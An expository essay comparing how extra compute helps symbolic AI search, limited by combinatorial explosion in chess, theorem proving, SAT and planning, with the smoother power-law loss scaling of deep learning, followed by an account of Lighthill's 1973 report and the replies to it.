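# Combinatorial explosion in symbolic AI and smooth scaling in deep learning

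## Symbolic AI, deep learning and the curves used to compare them

Symbolic AI and deep learning are two approaches to making computers do things that require intelligence in people. Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols using rules that programmers write, usually by searching through possible steps. It dominated the field from the mid-1950s into the 1980s. Deep learning, the approach behind today's chatbots and coding agents, adjusts the numbers inside a large neural network until its outputs fit a set of examples. Extra computing power improves the results of both, but in very different ways, and the difference affects how much to trust forecasts of AI progress.

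### The early programs

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. It searched for proofs of theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of logic, and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter. One of its proofs was shorter than the one in the book. In 1957 the three built the General Problem Solver to work on any problem that could be stated formally. It compared the current situation with the goal and picked a step that reduced the difference. James Slagle's SAINT (1961) solved integration problems from first-year calculus. Dendral, a Stanford project that began in 1964, identified organic molecules from laboratory measurements and relied more on knowledge that chemists supplied.

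Most of this work was based on search. The program starts from a situation, considers every step the rules allow, then every step that could follow each of those, and so on. A search tree is the branching diagram of all these sequences. In noughts and crosses, it has nine branches at the root, one for each opening move, and eight more under each of those. The branching factor, written $b$, is the average number of options at each step. With $b = 3$, a search ten steps deep has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, different paths. A heuristic is a rule or estimate for choosing which possibilities to examine first or skip, such as "look at captures before quiet moves" in chess.

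Programs needed heuristics because the number of paths multiplies with every added step. In a 1973 report, the mathematician James Lighthill blamed this growth, called the combinatorial explosion, for much of the disappointment with AI.

### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a large amount of simple arithmetic arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Deep learning uses many layers. Programmers choose the layout and the training procedure, but they don't write the rules that the trained weights encode.

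*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains how a developer trains a network on text. The developer starts with random weights and feeds in a passage. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), using only the text that came before. The training program scores those probabilities against the token that follows, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the true text more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

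OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the process in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The equivalence is exact because a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes at least $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so better predictions make smaller files. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

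Loss is the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69. Averaging over all the tokens gives the model's loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

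Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train or run a program. A machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second would complete a training run of $10^{19}$ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, in a little under three hours.

All of this concerns pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, though he considers the loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

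### Logarithms, power laws and exponentials

A power law is a relationship in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For example, doubling the side of a square quadruples its area, whatever the starting size. The table shows how a rising power law, a falling power law, a logarithm and an exponential change as the input grows tenfold three times.

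| Input $x$ | Logarithmic, $\log_{10} x$ | Rising power law, $x^{0.5}$ | Falling power law, $x^{-0.05}$ | Exponential, $2^x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.89 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 0.79 | about $10^{30}$ |
| 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 0.71 | about $10^{301}$ |

Each tenfold step in the input adds 1 to the logarithm, multiplies the rising power law by about 3.2, and multiplies the falling one by about 0.89. The exponential's multiplier grows with each step, and by the third step its output is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

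Exhaustive search belongs in the last column when $x$ is the depth of the tree. The depth it can reach grows with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a constant number of steps. Loss in deep learning roughly follows the falling power law. The exponent in the table is only illustrative, but a small exponent is realistic. A tenfold increase in compute therefore reduces the loss only modestly, and progress takes a lot of compute in both approaches.

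### Three plots that share a name

People use "the scaling curve" to mean at least three different plots, and mistaking one for another causes a lot of confusion.

Plotting loss against compute for a fixed method comes closest to a controlled experiment. A researcher picks a recipe (a network design, a training method, a source of text), trains models at several budgets and records each model's loss. After the researcher subtracts the loss that no amount of scale removes, the points tend to lie near a straight line on logarithmic axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says this pattern holds over "large but finite regimes". Slopes differ between experimental settings, so the book treats the line as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

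A curve of the best loss against date is a time trend. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight segments to these losses by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Converted from logarithms, these rates mean that the typical probability the newest model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

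That is a striking change, but labs don't control the date, and plotting progress against it combines the effects of more chips, more money, better text and better methods. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart but wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

A calculation shows why he would want it. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss follows the falling power law in the table, and that a lab's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses for notable models. The reducible loss then falls by about 7% a year. If the lab instead keeps its compute constant for two years and fits all three years of growth into the third, a plot of reducible loss by date stays flat and then drops 19% in a single year, even though the relationship between loss and compute hasn't changed.

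Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model of about March 2026 then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once, with spare computing power left for quick further increases. gw doesn't claim to know this, only that it is the default explanation that others have to beat. The timing fits, but the time trend can't distinguish this explanation from a real speed-up in research unless we know the compute behind each model.

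The remaining plot shows ability, measured as a score on tasks, against compute or date. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Models without such reasoning advanced by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several of four ability measures but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

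A line through the best scores also doesn't show which company set each one. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the index by company and found that the 2024 acceleration was largely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025. Each company roughly doubled its pace once, which differs from continual acceleration across the industry.

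A model's ability can also improve while its loss barely changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153 over the same period. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and reasoning. He also notes that the loss figures may not be comparable, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and the chart may not correct for that.

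Results are similar for models with publicly downloadable weights. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that their ability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as the ability of the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. He is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

### Bends and shifts

A bend is a departure from the fitted curve, or a lasting change in its slope, in either direction. Suppose a lab fits a curve to runs of up to $10^{22}$ FLOP and then uses the same recipe to train a model at $10^{24}$. If the loss is well above the curve, and larger runs are further above it, the curve has bent and additional compute reduces the loss by less than the lab had planned on.

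A shift is a move to a better curve because the algorithm or the data improved. The old curve still describes the old recipe, which the lab no longer uses. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured shifts directly. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them at budgets of up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Loss would have been a poor measure because the training text varied. At the largest budget, the improvement in data was worth 12.0 times as much compute and the improvement in models 3.7 times. A developer who swapped the 2019 text for the 2025 text could therefore match the old score with roughly a twelfth of the compute.

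Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for large models, which have room for mediocre text that would crowd out something useful in a small one. They also think that compute savings understate the contribution of model research. As networks grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much of the research has gone into raising the size at which these problems appear. Such work would let the curve continue where it might otherwise have bent, but would not shift it at a small budget.

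Some improvements change the slope of the curve as well as its position. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new network design might help only as much as 1.1 times the compute in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP, but as much as 4 times the compute in a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. A researcher who tested the design on small models would hardly notice the benefit.

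*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, based on extrapolation, to two changes whose benefit grew with scale. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The second was dividing the compute budget better between model size and training text. If that is right, some of the progress that seems to have come from a steady flow of inventions came from larger compute budgets.

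A kink in a time trend is therefore weak evidence of a bend, because it can also come from a burst of spending, a shift, a change in how the loss was measured, or several of these at once.

### The forecaster's question

Enthusiasm for the first AI search programs gave way to funding cuts in the 1970s. A second boom, built on programs that encoded the rules of human specialists, faded around the end of the 1980s. A forecaster who knows only this record would predict that the present boom will stall too.

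The usual reply is that in deep learning, a curve fitted to measurements relates an input that can be bought to an output that can be scored, and the curve has been tested on points not used to fit it. Forecasters have to decide whether such a curve is a reason to treat the present boom differently.

A curve can be regular and still predict that a method will fail. The growth of a search tree is regular, and a researcher in 1965 could have calculated from the branching factor $b$ and the depth how hopeless an exhaustive search of chess would be. A curve's value to a forecaster depends on what it implies about the resources needed for the next improvement and on whether the score tracks anything people want. The comparison with the past also assumes that earlier researchers had nothing equivalent, which could be wrong.

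The answer also depends on the choice of plot. Someone who extends OpenAI's loss-by-date line from 2026 assumes that both the spending and the discoveries will continue. Someone who extends a curve of loss against compute assumes only that the same recipe will keep working at sizes nobody has tried.

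## How the number of possibilities outruns computing power

A search tree with branching factor $b$ has about $b^d$ positions at depth $d$, and unless $b$ is small, the levels above add little to the total. A computer that can examine $N$ positions therefore reaches a depth of about $\log N / \log b$. Making it a thousand times faster adds $\log 1000 / \log b$ levels regardless of its original speed, and Lighthill based his argument on this arithmetic.

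### Chess

A half-move in chess is one turn by one player. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives the average branching factor, the number of moves available at each turn, as about 35. Looking four half-moves ahead therefore means examining $35^4$, or 1.5 million, positions, and looking eight ahead means about 2.3 trillion. At a million positions a second, four half-moves take 1.5 seconds and eight take 26 days. A machine a thousand times faster can search six half-moves in about 1.8 seconds, which is one more move for each side than the slower machine can search in roughly the same time.

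Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, did the sum for a whole game. He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so that a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly $10^3$ possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives $10^{120}$. He wrote that a machine checking one variation every microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. (His own figures give more than $10^{106}$ years, so he was being generous.)

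To avoid searching to the end of the game, Shannon proposed stopping after a few moves and scoring the positions there with a rough formula. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for things like weak pawns. The program then works backwards through the tree, choosing the move with the highest score on its own turns and assuming the move with the lowest on the opponent's. This procedure, called minimax, still has to score every position at the chosen depth. Shannon estimated that looking ahead three moves for each side would take about $10^9$ evaluations. At one microsecond per evaluation, a speed he considered very optimistic for the time, the program would need more than 16 minutes per move.

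### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as minimax with less work. Suppose the program has found a move for White that keeps the game level. It then looks at another move and finds that Black can reply by winning White's queen for nothing. It can drop that move without looking at Black's other replies, because White already has something better. Another reply might be even worse for White, but that wouldn't change the choice.

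The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it always tries the best one first, the number of positions at the deepest level falls from $b^d$ to

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1,$$

where the brackets round $d/2$ up and down. Marsland credits the most elegant proof of this to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. The exponent halves because, to reject a move, the program needs only one good reply to it. The tree keeps its full width on alternate levels and narrows to a single move on the levels between.

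With the best move ordering, alpha-beta search examines about 3 million positions to look eight half-moves ahead in chess, instead of 2.3 trillion. The effective branching factor drops from 35 to its square root, about 5.9, so a machine a thousand times faster can search just under four half-moves deeper instead of just under two. With the worst ordering, alpha-beta saves nothing, but chess programmers have reported search trees within 50% of the minimum size. Alpha-beta therefore roughly doubles the depth a program can reach.

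Programs can save more by dropping moves that merely look bad. Shannon favoured this selective strategy, and cited an experiment in which a chess master considered just 44 positions before choosing a move. Marsland, 36 years later, called such pruning "error prone and dangerous", because a program may discard the key move near the top of the tree. Alpha-beta avoids this risk, and so can't cut as deeply.

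### A* and the value of a good estimate

Route-finding problems and puzzles have no opponent, so a search needs some other reason to skip possibilities. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, described an algorithm called A* that uses an estimate of the distance still to go. For each place $n$ that the search has reached, it computes

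$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is the estimated cost from $n$ to the goal. The program repeatedly picks the unexplored place with the smallest $f$ and adds its neighbours to the list. It stops when the place it picks is the goal.

On a road map, $h$ could be the straight-line distance to the destination. No road is shorter than that, so the estimate is never too high. Hart and his co-authors proved that A* finds a shortest route under this condition. When the program picks the goal because it has the smallest $f$, every route still on the list would be at least as long. If $h$ is zero everywhere, the search spreads out in all directions. The closer $h$ is to the true remaining distance, the more places the program can ignore.

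Felner, Korf and Hanan (2011), in *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics*, measured how the estimate of remaining moves affects the size of a search on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with four pegs. The player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 15 disks and a crude estimate that assumed unlimited pegs, the search expanded 372 million positions. The best estimate, which used a precomputed table of exact solution lengths for 14 disks, reduced that to 122,128, about 3,000 times fewer.

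Adding disks erased most of that gain. With the same kind of estimate, the search expanded 6.2 million positions for 16 disks and 101 million for 17. This comparison slightly understates the heuristic's benefit, because the table still covered only 14 disks and so missed more of the larger puzzles.

The puzzle also shows that $b^d$ can overstate the problem. Solving it with six disks takes 17 moves, and there are about 6 billion paths of that length, but the disks have only $4^6$, or 4,096, possible arrangements. Most of the paths are the same moves in a different order. A program can avoid this repetition by storing the arrangements it has already reached, but this uses memory, and each added disk still multiplies the number of arrangements by four.

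Even a nearly perfect heuristic may not be enough if the program must find the shortest solution. Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, calculated how many positions A* must expand when its estimate is never off by more than a small constant. One of their tasks is to move the top block of a tower to the bottom. With an error of one step, A* must expand at least 254 positions for a tower of 8 blocks and 2.6 million for a tower of 14.

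In another task, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With an even number of balls, the same tiny error makes A* search about half of all reachable positions, because the robot can take the balls in any order and each order gives an equally short plan. Helmert and Röger suggest that researchers look for such symmetries instead of refining the estimate. Programs that accept longer plans solved the whole standard set of these ball-carrying tasks in a few milliseconds.

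### Theorem proving by resolution

In 1965 John Alan Robinson published resolution, a single rule of inference designed for computers. It works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. From "A or B" and "not A or C", the rule derives "B or C". To prove a theorem, a program adds the theorem's negation to the axioms and keeps deriving clauses until it reaches a contradiction. Resolution also handles general statements by finding substitutions that make clauses match, so a program can apply "every human is mortal" to Socrates.

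Each derived clause can combine with all the others. A hundred clauses make 4,950 pairs. If one pair in ten gives a new clause (an invented but plausible rate), the program has about 600 clauses after one round, 18,000 after two and 16 million after three. Almost all of these clauses are irrelevant to the theorem. A good rule for choosing which pairs to try first can help a great deal, as long as a short proof exists.

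In 1985 Armin Haken proved that for some very simple theorems it doesn't. His example was the pigeonhole principle, which states that $n+1$ pigeons can't occupy $n$ holes without sharing. To express it in clauses, let $p_{i,j}$ mean that pigeon $i$ sits in hole $j$. For each pigeon, one clause requires it to sit in at least one hole:

$$p_{i,1} \lor p_{i,2} \lor \dots \lor p_{i,n}.$$

For each hole and each pair of pigeons, another clause forbids them to share it:

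$$\neg p_{i,j} \lor \neg p_{i',j}.$$

With 10 holes and 11 pigeons, that makes 561 clauses. They contradict one another, and a resolution program has to derive the contradiction.

Haken showed that every such derivation has a size of at least $2^{cn}$ for some fixed positive $c$ once $n$ is large enough, which *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) writes as $2^{\Omega(n)}$. A straightforward proof has a length of about $2^n$ times a polynomial, and *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* describes Haken's result as showing that this is almost the best possible. At that rate, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more holes.

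The lack of a short proof is a stricter limit than the size of a search tree. With luck or a good heuristic, a program can find a chess move without searching most of the tree, but no heuristic can spare it a long proof when no short one exists.

The limit comes from resolution, though, not from the theorem. A person proves the pigeonhole principle by counting, which resolution cannot do compactly. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) recounts that logicians have found polynomial-size proofs in stronger systems, which allow steps such as proving lemmas or introducing abbreviations. But a program using these systems has far more possible steps to choose from, which raises the branching factor even though the proof is shorter.

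Some stronger systems do not help either. In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, Braun (2026) studied a version of resolution that can also reason about whether sums are odd or even. With substantial assistance from Claude and GPT models, he proved that it still needs exponentially long proofs for a variant of the pigeonhole principle in which each pigeon's hole number is written in binary. In the smallest case his bound covers, with about 4.3 billion holes, any proof has more than $10^{55}$ lines.

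### What Cook and Karp added

Haken's theorem rules out only one method, but in the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Richard Karp had already given researchers a reason to doubt, for a very wide range of problems, that any method would always be fast.

The central problem is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause in a given set hold. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ possible assignments, but checking any one of them is quick. SAT therefore belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.

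Cook proved in 1971 that a computer can translate any problem in NP into SAT in polynomial time. *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (2019) notes that Leonid Levin proved this independently. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, and problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete. In 1972 Karp showed that 21 problems are NP-complete, including colouring the nodes of a network so that no neighbours match and finding a round trip that visits every node once.

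Before this, a researcher whose scheduling program took exponential time could reasonably blame the program. Afterwards, the researcher might learn that a fast method guaranteed to work on every case would also provide a fast method for many famous problems for which nobody had found one. That is strong evidence that no such method exists, but not proof, because nobody has shown that NP-complete problems require more than polynomial time.

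The practical difference between polynomial and exponential growth is clearest in what a faster machine adds.

| Work required | Example | Gain from a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| $n^3$ | Multiplying two $n \times n$ tables of numbers by the school method | Tables 10 times as wide |
| $2^n$ | Trying every assignment to $n$ variables | 10 more variables |
| $35^{d/2}$ | Chess with alpha-beta, best case | 3.9 half-moves |
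| $35^d$ | Chess, exhaustive | 1.9 half-moves |
| $250^d$ | The board game Go, exhaustive | 1.3 half-moves |

With polynomial growth, speed multiplies the size of the problem a computer can handle. With exponential growth, it only adds to it.

### Planning

A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into a desired one. In STRIPS, a classic way of describing such problems, each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and postconditions, which are true after it.

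A standard toy example is a robot arm rearranging blocks on a table. Three labelled blocks have 13 arrangements: one with every block directly on the table, six with a tower of two beside a single block, and six with all three in one tower. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, ten have about 59 million, and twenty have about $3 \times 10^{20}$.

Yet this problem is easy if any plan will do. The arm can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, with at most two moves per block. Twenty blocks need no more than 40 moves, and a program can write out the plan without searching. But *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) cites proofs that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

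Bylander proved that for planners that must accept any problem written in this form, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers generally expect the hardest of them to be harder than anything in NP. One reason is that a plan can be exponentially long. A hundred true-or-false conditions allow about $10^{30}$ situations, and a plan may have to pass through an enormous number of them, so even checking the plan could take too long.

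The planning problem stays PSPACE-complete even when no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. Bylander found a few restrictions that do guarantee polynomial time. A slightly modified blocks world satisfies one of them, and another is that actions have no preconditions. He remarked that, of these restrictions, only the last seemed to make planning easy for means-ends analysis, the method of reducing differences that the General Problem Solver used. He concluded that the results were "not encouraging for domain-independent planning".

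### Why hard problems are often easy in practice

All these theorems concern the worst case. A problem is NP-complete if some of its instances can encode every other problem in NP, but the instances people want to solve may be easier.

*Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) reports that modern SAT solvers routinely handle practical problems with millions of variables and clauses. A million variables have about $10^{301,030}$ assignments, so the solvers clearly don't try them all. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify hardware and software, design circuits and make plans. According to *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012), SAT solvers helped validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor.

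Most of these programs use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. Given the clause "not A or B", for example, if the solver has made A true, then B must be true. It repeats this process until it finds a solution or reaches a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible, adds a new clause that forbids that combination, and goes back to an earlier guess. A single learned clause can rule out a vast number of assignments before the solver tries them.

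Mathematicians have used SAT solvers to produce proofs far too long for anyone to write by hand. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one could colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all had the same colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. There are about $10^{2,355}$ ways to colour 7,825 numbers. Despite this combinatorial explosion, the solver finished in about two days on a supercomputer, producing a proof of some 200 terabytes.

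These solvers still take exponential time in the worst case. Their learning step is a form of resolution, so Haken's bound applies to them, and a pigeonhole formula with a few thousand clauses can be harder for them than an industrial one with millions. They also need exponential time on formulas made of random clauses, so their speed on industrial problems must come from some property that random formulas lack.

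One candidate is community structure, in which variables form clusters with many links inside each cluster and few between them. A chip made of modules would naturally produce such formulas, and *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) looked for general features of this kind that most industrial formulas share. But clusters can't be the whole explanation, because *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proved that SAT remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. It also proved that some kinds of randomly generated formulas that imitate the clusters of industrial ones almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs.

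The number of variables is a poor predictor of how long a solver will take. An exhaustive search checks $2^n$ combinations of values, and engineers usually run the solver to find out whether a particular problem requires close to that many checks.

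## Lighthill's diagnosis of 1973 and the replies to it

The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider's opinion. The job went to James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work in fluid dynamics, partly because he had never worked on AI. After two months of reading, conversation and letters, Lighthill (1972) offered a "highly personal view" in *Artificial Intelligence*. The Council published it with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

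The survey may have been less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the Council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stayed close to practical problems. This background helps explain his conclusions but doesn't affect whether his mathematical argument was right. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up as a result of the survey.

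Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that replace people for a specific purpose, such as reading print, translating or proving theorems. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system, which researchers could compare with experiments on people and animals. The B in category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", and the category covered programs that imitate a human skill without doing a useful job. Many of these had no body, such as programs that played chess or solved puzzles about toy blocks.

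Lighthill thought that A and C had achieved respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped, and that B had done much worse. Since only B connected A and C, he doubted that AI was a single field.

### One cause for many disappointments

Lighthill discussed the disappointments area by area, but he singled out researchers' failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied as a general cause. He defined this explosion as an obstacle to building a "self-organising system on a large knowledge base", which arises because the number of possible ways to group the base's elements grows explosively as the base gets larger.

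In Lighthill's definition, the number of possibilities grows with how much the program knows, rather than with depth as in a search tree. Suppose a program has to find the five facts that together solve a problem, and it checks every group of five. With 100 facts there are about 75 million groups, and with 1,000 facts there are about 8.3 trillion. Ten times the knowledge therefore means about 110,000 times the work, so the program gets slower as it learns more. If the solution could involve any number of facts, each new fact would double the number of groups.

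Lighthill's clearest example was theorem proving. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers hoped to run proof-finding procedures from mathematical logic on computers. Lighthill reported that those most involved now blamed their disappointment on the combinatorial explosion "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Their explanation is correct for exhaustive methods. He thought the explosion also limited the practical use of resolution.

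Language was a harder case for Lighthill's argument, because Terry Winograd had recently written a program that could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks and stack them on instruction. Lighthill admired this work enough to add a postscript about it. But a large computer could barely hold a slow conversation about the blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to oppose "violently" any extension to a much wider subject.

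Lighthill applied the same diagnosis to learning. One approach to speech recognition was to give a machine samples of known words from more and more speakers so that it gradually improved. He thought the combinatorial explosion made this feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, but he gave no calculation. Many deep learning systems also learn from labelled examples, so his argument, if correct, would have ruled out much more than symbolic AI.

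### Heuristics as borrowed intelligence

Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but he saw a heuristic program as one that stored a large amount of knowledge from human experience. For example, a route-finding program needed a human estimate of how near each place was to the goal. He argued that if the only programs that succeeded were heuristic ones, they succeeded because of human intelligence, and that this was "a serious setback" to the more extreme hopes for AI.

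Lighthill cited Dendral, the Stanford chemistry program, as his example of success. He attributed its good results to extremely careful study of how chemical structures relate to laboratory measurements.

Chess was his more discouraging example. After about 25 years of research, the best programs played at the level of an English county club player, and masters beat them easily. The formula for scoring positions came entirely from human knowledge. The computer contributed only speed, reliability and what he called "biddability", meaning that it followed instructions.

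Lighthill's arguments leave AI with a dilemma. The combinatorial explosion defeats general methods, while specialised methods need people to supply the knowledge afresh for each new subject. A program that acquired the knowledge for itself would escape the dilemma, but he thought the explosion was an obstacle to that too.

### What the critics answered

John McCarthy of Stanford University, who invented the programming language Lisp, reviewed the report in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. Shannon's chess calculation of 1950 shows that he was right about the history. But his objection shows only that researchers knew about the problem, not that they could overcome it. McCarthy also conceded that some had briefly been too optimistic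 about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

He also disputed Lighthill's account of chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually blundered because they failed to examine an important line of play, not because they misjudged the position at the end of one. The procedure for choosing lines therefore mattered more than the scoring formula, and newer programs often had simpler formulas. This corrects a factual error but doesn't weaken the dilemma much. If programmers use their own knowledge of chess to write the rules for choosing lines, the program still depends on human knowledge, though in a different part.

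Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, considered combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against category B. One of Sutherland's two answers was that it didn't matter whether people supplied the heuristics, because working out how to express human knowledge in a form programs could use was a scientific problem in its own right. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not show that a program could become generally intelligent without people writing down what it needed to know.

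Sutherland gave a better answer to Lighthill's doubt that even heuristics could cope with very large knowledge bases, calling it "almost an act of faith" because nobody could yet know. Lighthill had good grounds for saying that programs couldn't check every combination, but he had not shown that every method of choosing among them must also fail. Sutherland admitted, however, that no solution was in sight for getting a program to create its own heuristics.

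Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, asked whether any general principles governed the use of heuristics. Lighthill suspected there were none. Needham pointed out that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had already found one, in their theorem about A*, but he doubted that there was much more to find.

Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, listed several more in his own reply, including alpha-beta pruning. He could have made more of that example, because alpha-beta reduces the search without any stored human knowledge of chess and works for other two-player games. General principles did exist, but they were not enough to overcome the explosion, since alpha-beta at best halves the exponent and A* is only as good as the estimate of distance that someone gives it.

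Michie objected more strongly to the three categories. He thought the bridge between A and C was a theory of intelligence, and that robots were equipment for testing it. He said that choosing "building robots" as the bridge was like saying that wind tunnels, rather than aerodynamics, link aircraft engineering to the flight of birds. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) described the scientific goal of AI as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found". McCarthy also complained that the categories had no place for studying problem solving for its own sake. Both men had a strong case against the classification, but programs face the same combinatorial explosion whether they are built for pure science or for a factory.

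Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, agreed with Lighthill about the technology. He thought AI's main scientific value lay in precise theories of human thought that researchers could test by running them as programs, and he suggested calling this work "cognitive science". He also noted that playing master chess, following a conversation at a cocktail party and reading an aunt's handwriting all seem to require people to combine a wide range of knowledge "in a flash".

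He didn't use this observation against Lighthill, but it points to a difficulty with Lighthill's argument. People have very large knowledge bases and evidently don't check every combination, so the explosion can't be a limit on intelligence in general. Lighthill had partly allowed for this by suggesting that software might never be able to simulate the brain's powers of self-organisation, but that claim needs a separate argument because counting combinations doesn't establish it.

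### The debate at the Royal Institution

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate in London in which Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory opposed Lighthill. Edinburgh University's AI institute hosts the recording, *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (1973). The programme description is titled *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*.

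In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy wrote that good amateur chess after 25 years was not necessarily a disappointment, and asked, "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?" Geneticists prefer fruit flies because they breed quickly, and McCarthy thought chess was similarly useful to AI researchers as a small, convenient problem for experiments.

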